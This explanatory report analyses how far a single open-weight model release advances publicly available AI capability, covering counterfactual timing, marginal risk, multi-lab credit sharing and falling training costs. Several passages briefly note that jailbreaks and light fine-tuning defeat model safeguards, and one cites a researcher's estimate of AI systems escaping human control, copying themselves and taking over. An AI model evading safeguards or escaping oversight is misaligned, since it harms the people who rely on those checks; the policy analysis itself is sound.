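# How far a single open-weight release advances what anyone can obtain

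## What a release adds, and how to count it in months

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published such models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is available only through the developer's own service. It is hard to say how much the public gains when a developer publishes the weights of a capable model, because training gets cheaper, algorithms improve, and a rival might have published something as good a few weeks later. Some people conclude that a release barely speeds up a spread already under way, while others hold that each release near the frontier decisively expands what everyone can do. The two sides disagree about how many months earlier a release makes a capability available.

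### What weights are and where they come from

A language model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, so whatever the model learns is stored in them (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program for running them has the model.

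In pre-training, the largest stage of training, a model learns from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. Post-training then refines the base model through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones). Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

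Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, and (much more speculatively) 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's closed GPT-5. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that training produces per unit of compute. As it grows, reaching any fixed level of capability takes less compute. Developers can also reduce the compute they need through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A derivative model is one made by modifying or distilling a released model.

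### Closed, open-weight and open-source

Access to a model comes in degrees. A company may keep a model to itself, offer it inside one application, let programmers send it requests, or let customers fine-tune it on the company's machines. In all of these cases, the company can still change the model, watch how people use it, or switch it off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (Zhang, 2026) draws the critical boundary where the weights become public, because the developer's control ends there.

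Most models beyond that boundary are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) publishes a formal definition of open-source AI, which requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Anyone must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Few well-known models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the required data information. The models that do qualify come mostly from non-profit and research groups. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) classes OLMo, Pythia, SmolLM and Marin as open-source, and Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, the main Chinese model families, as open-weight.

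The weights matter most in counting how many months a release advances what anyone can obtain. Without the training data and code, nobody can rebuild the model from scratch, but anyone with the weights can run, fine-tune and distil it, so its capability is public. A full training recipe would also help other developers train their next models sooner.

### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August. People download it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and OpenAI cannot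 recall those copies.

Hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. Licences are also weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models despite a licence that explicitly forbade it. Users can also leave out external filters, and a modest amount of fine-tuning often removes a model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests.

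A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later, but it can never close a model once the weights are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of managing open-weight models. Some developers therefore release in stages. With GLM-5.3, for example, the Chinese developer Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. In a staged release like this, the count of months starts on the day the weights become available for download, which can be well after the announcement.

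### The public capability floor

Judging whether one model has reached another's level requires a common scale. A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) works badly over long periods, because models eventually answer nearly everything on it. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a method that resembles the statistics behind standardised exams. It uses results from models that have taken the same tests to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on the same numerical scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to 41 benchmarks.

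The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of software task a model could complete. Such an index can underrate a model that is very good at one thing and overrate a model whose developer has tuned it to the benchmarks.

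Given such a scale, let the public capability floor, F(t), be the highest score among all models that the public can download at date t. Since nobody can recall a release, F(t) never falls; it stays level until a better open-weight model appears and then jumps. Only people with suitable hardware can use these models, and the largest take substantial computing power and skill to run, let alone fine-tune. The relevant score is the one a capable user can get from the weights after modifying them, which may be higher than the score the developer reports.

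Now suppose a developer releases a model with score c₀ at date t₀. Imagine the same world without that release, and let T(c) be the date on which some other open-weight model would have reached level c. For every level above the old floor and up to c₀,

counterfactual advance at level c = T(c) − t₀.

For levels at or below the old floor the advance is zero, because the public already had them.

In a made-up case, the floor stands at 100 and a developer releases a model that scores 110. With or without that release, rivals publish a model scoring 105 two months later and one scoring 112 five months later.

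| Months after the release | Floor with the release | Floor without it | Difference in points | Point-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 to 5 | 110 | 105 | 5 | 15 |
| After 5 | 112 | 112 | 0 | 0 |

The release advanced public capability by two months for a task that needs level 104, since the rival model at 105 would have sufficed, and by five months for a task that needs level 108. Both figures are correct, but each is incomplete without the level it applies to. If a dangerous use becomes practical only at 108, the two-month figure is irrelevant to it.

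The area between the two floors is 10 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 35 point-months. Adding it up by level gives the same total, because the five points from 100 to 105 each arrive two months early and the five from 105 to 110 each arrive five months early. Dividing 35 by the ten new points gives an average advance of 3.5 months. The 35 depends on the index's arbitrary unit, so it is useful only for comparing releases on the same scale.

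### Lag, lead and advance

In public arguments, people often use the lag or the lead in place of the counterfactual advance, mostly because both are easy to measure. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level and an open-weight model reaching it. The lead is the number of points by which a release beats the previous best open-weight model.

Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, illustrates both the lead and the lag. It scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. GLM-5.1, the best open-weight model until then, had come out thirteen days earlier and scores 149.9, so the lead was 1.7 points. That is small next to the uncertainty, since Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 alone runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had been available since 18 November 2025, so the lag was about five months. Neither figure is enough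 to tell when someone else would have published an open-weight model that scored 151.6.

The lag is measured against the closed frontier, the best closed model that customers can use at a given date. It varies with what is tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months on the general index in May 2026 and six to seven months on cyber capabilities in October. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities circulate without safeguards.

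Two releases that trail the closed frontier by the same amount can differ widely in how far they advance what anyone can obtain. A release with a four-month lag may bring a capability forward by two weeks if three other developers are about to publish equally good weights, or by a year if every other open developer is far behind.

The lead is closer to the target. On release day it equals the gap between the two floors, ten points in the made-up case, but it doesn't measure how long that gap would have lasted. The lead can be equally large whether the rest of the field is stagnant or about to jump.

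Only the counterfactual advance measures that duration, and nobody can observe it because the world without the release did not happen. Timing how long a rival takes to catch up does not quite solve this, since the rival can learn from the released model. Suppose that in the made-up case the developer of the 112 model got there in five months only by distilling the released one, and would otherwise have needed nine. The advance at level 108 is then nine months, although an observer would see a replacement after five. The release also brings forward levels that it never reached itself, since 112 arrives four months early. The area grows from 35 to 63 point-months. The observed wait can also overstate the advance, for instance if a rival holds back a finished model because someone else's release has taken the attention it hoped for.

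### Many releases at once, and the relation to risk

Measuring a contribution by how much sooner it makes something available is an older idea. *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (Haggstrom, 2014) discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to value discoveries this way, and raises a difficult case in which two teams announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. If the proof would have taken another ten years without either team, then neither team individually made it available any sooner, because the other already had a proof, but together they made it available ten years sooner.

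Open-weight releases have the same problem. If two developers had each published a model scoring 110 on the same day in the example above, each release would have an advance of zero at every level, but together they would account for all 35 point-months. The advances of single releases therefore do not add up to the effect of open release as a practice. A developer deciding about one model can reasonably take its rivals' plans as given. A government considering a rule for all developers has to calculate T(c) without any of the releases the rule would prevent, and the resulting advance could be far larger.

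Policy documents more often use a related concept, marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presented a framework for assessing marginal risk and found that the research available at the time was insufficient to characterise it. Marginal risk concerns harm and is usually measured against whatever exists on release day, including closed models, while the counterfactual advance concerns time and is measured against a baseline that keeps moving after release day. A release might add a serious risk that would have arrived three weeks later anyway, or bring a harmless skill forward by a year. Both concepts are less useful when analysts assess releases one at a time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that increments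 that each look acceptable can compound into a substantial increase in total risk.

### What evidence can bear on an unobserved date

Every estimate of T(c) must be indirect. Cost models use the compute behind a release to estimate when, given cheaper chips and better algorithms, other developers could have afforded to train an equal model. They don't show whether any of those developers would have done so and published the weights.

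Lags, leads and replacement times all come from benchmark records. Replacement time is the wait until a different developer openly releases an equal or better model. Of the three, it comes closest to measuring how far a single release advances what anyone can obtain, though with the errors already described. Testing individual releases on dangerous tasks can reveal a lead that a general index misses, or show that a model with an impressive general score added nothing new in a field such as biology.

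Past cases give partial evidence of what would have happened without a release. OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, so the dates at which outsiders matched it show how long catching up takes without the weights, though they did have OpenAI's published description. With DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights were released in January 2025, we can observe how rivals behave once they have the weights. Records of derivative models and their users cannot establish dates on their own, but they do indicate how heavily later models relied on an earlier release. The more they relied on it, the more a short replacement time understates the advance.

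## Would the capability have spread anyway?

Almost nobody in this debate denies that AI capabilities spread. In a comment to the US government on open model weights, OpenAI (2024) wrote that today's frontier capabilities "will eventually proliferate widely". People disagree about how much one developer's release decision changes when that happens, and whether a difference of a few months matters.

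### The case that a release only pre-empts

EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, set out to build a model like GPT-3 and publish its weights. It explained why in a 2021 blog post, which InfoQ (2021) credits to co-founder Connor Leahy. Its central claim was that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage of GPT-3 by publishing the paper that described it, because the paper showed how simple such a model is to build for anyone with enough money. OpenAI itself put its lead over imitators at about six months at best. EleutherAI pointed to six other large language models, from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Huawei, Naver and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and argued that if volunteers with donated computing power could join that group, just about anyone could.

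EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and it thought that trying to keep the technology from them was futile. In its view, withholding weights would mostly affect academics and other people without much money. Leahy told VentureBeat that the spread of GPT-3-type models "will not be meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not", and that the collective's main influence would be to give access to people with little money. They could then do safety research that requires the weights, such as studying how a model works internally.

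The six models show that other organisations could build something like GPT-3, but how far a release advances public access depends on when one of them would have published the weights. EleutherAI assumes that the dangerous actors are rich enough to train their own models, and so would not need published ones. If much of the harm instead comes from people who could run a model but not train one, a rival's unpublished model is weak evidence of what those people would have had without the release.

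EleutherAI also limited its argument to models comparable to existing ones. It was confident that models of GPT-3's size were not catastrophically dangerous, because GPT-3 already existed and nothing terrible had happened. It said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do.

### The case that each release raises the floor

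*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while running it cost between 0.2 and 6 cents per 750-word prompt. Fine-tuning a finished model for a harmful purpose also costs far less than building one. A release therefore gives a capability to many more people than could have built it themselves, and the developer can't undo the release if the results are bad.

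They accept that the cost of matching an older model falls quickly, and they borrow a test from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who studied when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. One factor in that test is "counterfactual possession", or how likely an attacker or defender would be to get the knowledge without the publication. The more likely that is, the less the publication matters.

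Disclosing an ordinary software flaw tends to help defenders, because attackers would probably have found it themselves and the vendor can usually write a complete fix and send it out automatically. By contrast, publishing an AI model gives attackers far more than they would otherwise have, fixes are often partial, and nobody can make users install them. Users who want a forbidden function have a reason to keep the old version. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that open publication would favour attackers more as models improve, and Seger and colleagues repeat this conclusion with the same caution.

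Seger and colleagues say some models will be too risky to release "at least initially". The same models might become safe to publish once society has better defences. They are therefore recommending a delay, and its value depends on how long it lasts and how people use the time.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, made a related argument in 2026 after testing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by a few months on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk" and that the industry "shouldn't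 open-source dangerous capabilities".

An open-weight release can add to what people can obtain even when better closed models are already on sale, though people often say it adds little. If a closed model refuses a dangerous request, its customers don't really have that capability. Some can get around the refusals, since the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a closed developer can patch its model or cut people off. OpenAI says that it and Microsoft disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and that they could not have done so if those groups had been running the weights on their own machines.

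SaferAI's result does not show how much GLM-5.2 itself changed what people could obtain. That depends on which open-weight models already complied with such requests and how soon another equally capable one would have appeared.

### What to compare a release with

Both camps compare the world with a release to the world without it, but they imagine the second world differently. Kapoor and colleagues designed their marginal-risk framework partly to make people spell it out. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

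1. name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. estimate the risk that already exists without open models;
3. describe the defences that already exist;
4. look for evidence of what open models add to the risk, given those defences;
5. ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and judged six of the analyses incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk.

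In one of their two worked examples, automated searches for software flaws, the researchers judged the marginal risk low. Attackers had long had good tools for this, the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. In the other, sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged it considerable. Users can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a specific person, many such generators run on a laptop or phone, and anyone who has the weights can easily get around the restrictions of closed services.

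A finding of low marginal risk has to be checked again as models improve. Kapoor and colleagues reached theirs for cyber risk in February 2024, and said it depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reopens the question after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, which he describes as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. He also reports that more people and resources have gone into patching, and reads the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working.

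An analyst using the framework can compare an open release with the tools people have today, with a hypothetical world in which the developer offers the same model only through its own service, or with one in which a rival publishes an equal model three weeks later. In the last case, the marginal risk is roughly three weeks of extra exposure, so it depends directly on the counterfactual advance. Kapoor and colleagues don't offer the framework as a complete rule for release decisions, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks, account for what is lost by withholding a model, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

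In a November 2026 framework from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues scale the safety effort for a release to its marginal risk. A release that exceeds the closed frontier should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. One that matches the frontier needs standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance. For a release well below the frontier, simplified evaluation and community self-governance are enough.

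This is a sensible way to ration testing, but a long lag doesn't imply a small advance. A model nine months behind the best closed system but eight months ahead of every other open developer would qualify for light scrutiny, even though releasing it would greatly increase the capability available to the public.

The framework partly makes up for this with absolute limits. Under it, developers should suspend a release that crosses a "red line", such as a specified level of help with biological weapons. They should also judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it after fine-tuning it, and set capability thresholds lower than for a closed model, because they can't restrict access later.

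How risky OpenAI's gpt-oss appears depends heavily on whether it is judged by a relative or an absolute standard. Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it for misuse and compared the results with other open and closed models. The company's paper, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, concludes that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this standard is "a moving target". Within weeks, they write, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Those releases suggest that gpt-oss advanced public capability only briefly. They also support the objection, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

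### Three labs and twelve months

Suppose that labs A, B and C release equally capable open-weight models in months 0, 1 and 2, and that no one else would release one as capable until month 12. Assume for now that each lab decides independently and learns nothing from the others' models.

If only A holds back, the public gets the capability from B in month 1, so A's release advanced it by one month. If only B or only C holds back, nothing changes, because A has already published. These three effects add up to one month. But if all three hold back, the public waits until month 12, so the releases together advanced the capability by twelve months. No lab counts the other eleven months when it calculates the effect of its own release.

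The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint result among the people who produced it. Each lab's credit is the number of months it adds to what the labs before it had already achieved, averaged over every possible order in which the labs could decide to release. The order is used only to share credit and doesn't change the release dates. In the order C, B, A, for example, C gets ten months for moving the date from month 12 to month 2, B gets one month for moving it to month 1, and A gets one month for moving it to month 0.

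| Order of joining | Months credited to A | Months credited to B | Months credited to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

The averages add up to twelve, apart from rounding. A quicker way to get them is to split each month equally among the labs whose models are available. Only A's model is available during the first month, so A gets all of it. A and B split the second month, and all three labs split the remaining ten, which gives each about 3.3 months.

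Both camps can therefore be right. Lab A would delay the capability by only one month if it alone held back, and B alone would not delay it at all, but a rule for all three labs would delay it by a year. The Shapley shares divide responsibility or credit, so A would be mistaken to expect a 4.8-month delay from holding back.

How much a rule achieves also depends on whom it covers. If a country can regulate A and B but C is abroad, its law delays the capability's spread by two months, but if it can regulate only B and C, there is no delay. This is one reason people who agree about the dangers of open release may still disagree about national regulation.

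The one-month figure for A assumes that A knows B will publish. Suppose instead that B and C each have an independent 50% chance of publishing on schedule. If A holds back, there is a 50% chance of a one-month delay, a 25% chance of a two-month delay (B drops out but C goes ahead) and a 25% chance of a twelve-month delay. The expected delay is 0.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 4 months. If each rival has a 90% chance of publishing, the expected delay falls to 1.2 months. So "someone else would have done it" is a strong defence only when the developer has good reason to be confident that a rival will publish, because even a modest chance that every rival fails or changes its mind can account for most of the expected delay.

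The assumption of independent decisions matters even more. If B and C are publishing mainly because A did, or would hold back if A set an example, A's choice could make a difference of up to the full twelve months. But A's restraint might instead encourage C to release sooner and win the users that A gave up. We can't tell from the example which is more realistic, and the two camps often seem to be making different guesses.

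### Small steps and improving defences

The problem of the eleven missing months involves several labs at one moment. A similar problem arises over time, even with a single developer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it a "boiling frog" scenario, after the fable of a frog that stays in slowly heating water. Each release may add only slightly to the risk from existing technology, but after many such releases, a developer could release something unacceptably dangerous. To prevent this, the report says, companies or regulators should first set a stable threshold of tolerable risk and then compare marginal risk against it.

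Suppose a rule allows any release that raises expected harm by no more than 2% above what existing models make possible. Twenty successive releases that each add the full 2% would raise expected harm by about 49% (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49) without any developer breaking the rule. A fixed ceiling on expected harm would eventually stop the series.

The same report gives the standard reply, that defences improve in the meantime. If defenders cut expected harm by 2% after each release, it is almost unchanged after twenty releases. If they cut it by only 1%, it still rises by about 22%. The reply therefore depends on whether defences improve as fast as releases add harm. This also gives people in the first camp a reason to care about timing, because a capability that arrives six months early leaves defenders six months less to prepare.

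OpenAI made this argument in 2024. It compared the situation to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the vendor has a fix, and suggested that a developer with a seriously risky model could warn infrastructure providers or limit access before wide release. Some of the useful work is outside AI, such as synthetic DNA companies screening orders for dangerous sequences. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, which develops the open Inkling models, makes a similar argument. It proposes asking both whether a model is safe and whether the world around it is ready, and using staged releases while defenders prepare.

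Open release can help defenders too. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, says his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos finds this overstated. According to The Next Web, he says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

There is little evidence that defences are keeping up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI-related harms. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions for AI resilience, and Britain's AI Security Institute has offered grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems. But the report describes known spending as small compared with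 investment in AI itself. The reply is therefore plausible in principle, and more convincing for software, where defenders can use AI to find and patch flaws, than for biology, where a new vaccine or stockpile takes much longer.

### An attempt to count the deaths

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a rough estimate of the harm from releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that such releases would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody releases such a model and closed models have good safeguards against this use. Nearly all of that figure comes from a small chance of a catastrophe, and in most years nobody would die.

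Greenblatt reasoned from COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, and guessed that the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.3 points, or additional deaths from other kinds of attack. He stresses how uncertain the estimate is. It depends heavily on how many people who are at least slightly competent want to carry out such an attack, and a widely reported incident could inspire more.

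His figure for gpt-oss is much smaller, maybe 2,000 expected deaths. He thought it only about 25% likely that the model would, in retrospect, meet OpenAI's "high" threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2,000 also includes only the deaths that OpenAI's decision to release would add. Most of the harm would happen regardless, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others are publishing models anyway. Greenblatt wrote that the figure would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer, or if the others were always at least as careful as OpenAI, since nobody else would then soon publish an equally dangerous model.

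The two estimates thus differ partly in the way that one month differs from twelve in the three-lab example. Greenblatt didn't break down the 2,000 figure, but a 25% chance of 100,000 deaths a year is 25,000 expected deaths a year, or about 2,000 a month. The two estimates don't use identical thresholds, so this crude calculation only illustrates how much lower an estimate can be when it counts only the deaths from a short advance.

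Greenblatt nevertheless expected the release of gpt-oss to reduce total deaths over the longer term. His main worry is that far more powerful AI systems will escape human control, and he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies fine-tune models freely and study their internals, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. If this lowers the risk of takeover even slightly, the lives saved could outnumber those lost to bioterrorism. He didn't think ordinary economic benefits could justify releasing the more dangerous kind of model, because he put its expected damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that open weights would add that much to the economy.

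Someone could accept all of Greenblatt's death estimates and still reach the opposite conclusion. Greenblatt says that accepting that many deaths probably wouldn't make sense if he expected governments and companies to handle future risks well. The benefits would also shrink if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Critics objected that safety researchers had mostly worked with small models and made little use of DeepSeek's largest ones. If so, most of the research benefit would come without releasing anything near the frontier. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain, but expected researchers to use somewhat bigger models over time.

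He was reluctant to endorse the release strongly because of the deaths it could cause. He thought a company publishing a model with a reasonable chance of being above the amateur-bioweapon threshold would be taking "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. He accepted that OpenAI's tests showed gpt-oss was not much better than other open models at helping with biological weapons. But he thought the tests left open whether all models at this level were dangerous, and he considered that question more relevant to avoiding a race to the bottom. He expected open release to become harmful on balance once models could substantially speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help.

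## Falling training costs and when others could afford a model

A developer who argues that someone else would soon have published an equal model assumes that someone else could have afforded to train one. Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year, so more organisations can afford to do it. How long an organisation must wait depends on its budget and how fast the cost falls.

Suppose that reaching a certain capability costs C today and that this cost falls by a factor g each year. After t years it is C/gᵗ. An organisation with a budget of B can afford the capability once C/gᵗ has fallen to B, so it has to wait

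t = ln(C/B) / ln(g) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a model costs $100 million today and g is 3, an equal model will cost $33 million in a year, $11 million in two years, $3.7 million in three and $1.2 million in four. The cost reaches $1 million after about 4.2 years.

| Yearly fall in cost (g) | From $100 million to $1 million | To $10 million | To $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 25 months | 8 months |
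| 6 | 2.6 years | 15 months | 5 months |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 10 months | 3 months |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 7 months | 2 months |

The $1 million column might fit a small company or a university group. The right-hand column is more relevant to a large AI company with half the leader's budget. If an organisation's budget grows by a factor s each year, g × s replaces g in the formula. A group that starts with $1 million and doubles its spending every year would therefore wait 1.9 years at g = 6 instead of 2.6.

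### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Training costs fall because chip makers sell more computing power per dollar and developers find ways to reach the same capability with less of it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) observed that these two gains multiply. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Over the same seven years, chips improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient. Together, the two gains would have cut the cost 484-fold.

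*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware performs about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year and that algorithms improve about threefold. Together, these gains cut training costs by a factor of 3.9 a year, so a hundredfold fall takes 3.4 years instead of the 4.2 it would take with algorithmic progress alone. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, adding the hardware gain shortens the wait from 2.6 years to 2.2, and at sixtyfold it makes almost no difference. Most estimates of algorithmic progress count operations and don't include changes in their price. The table uses these estimates without adding the hardware gain, so its waits are slightly too long.

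Most estimates of "algorithmic" progress don't separate better algorithms from better training data, which also lets a developer reach a capability with less compute.

### Where the rates of 3, 6, 16 and 60 come from

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each result measured how well a model predicted text from Wikipedia or newspaper articles. The researchers started with a scaling law, a formula that relates prediction errors to a model's number of parameters and amount of training data. They let each parameter and each piece of data count for more in later years, and tested about 90 versions of the formula on models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months, which means it falls by a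 factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to annual factors of about 6.3 to 1.8.

This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so they leave out the reasoning models that have since set most of the records. Reinforcement learning trains these models to work through a problem at length before answering.

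The figure of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose common capability scale made it possible to use a wider range of tests. Its equation is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the researchers needed models that a developer had trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. To stay at the same capability while b rises that much, a developer can let the logarithm of compute fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which means using about one-sixth as much compute.

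The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Including statistical uncertainty, the range across the families is 1 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The highest estimate comes from a December 2025 analysis of this decline, which it calls catch-up progress. For each of a series of score thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis fitted a line through the successive records for the least training compute used to reach that score. The weighted average across thresholds was a fall of about 60 times a year, and the median was 16. Results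 for individual thresholds ranged from 2 to about 30,000.

The analysis combined these figures with other evidence to forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. At that rate, a fall from $100 million to $1 million would take about a year and a half, though the interval allows for anything from ten months to more than six and a half years.

The counterfactual advance should be estimated from catch-up progress, because a rival only has to match a model that already exists. The rival knows the goal is achievable and may be able to train on the existing model's outputs. Catch-up can be fast. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its open-weight Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to match a given model would fall about fortyfold in a year.

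### Why the fast rates may be too fast

That comparison also shows two of the problems. First, newer models may score well partly because their developers trained them for the benchmarks, or because test questions leaked into the training data. If so, a cheap model that matches an older one's score may still be worse at real work. Second, the tested version of Qwen3-30B-A3B is a reasoning model, which uses many more words to reach an answer, so higher running costs offset part of the saving in training.

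Tracking the cheapest model at each level can also overstate progress if the first model to reach that level used far more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 used an enormous amount of compute and was the first model in the data to reach one of the thresholds. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with far less. Algorithms had obviously not improved that much in a week. But when the analysis was rerun without Grok 3 and another suspected outlier, the average fell only from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16.

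The rate at which compute requirements fall also depends on the accuracy threshold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed to classify images halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88% accuracy. Someone who applied the faster rate to an ordinary capability would greatly underestimate how long rivals need to catch up.

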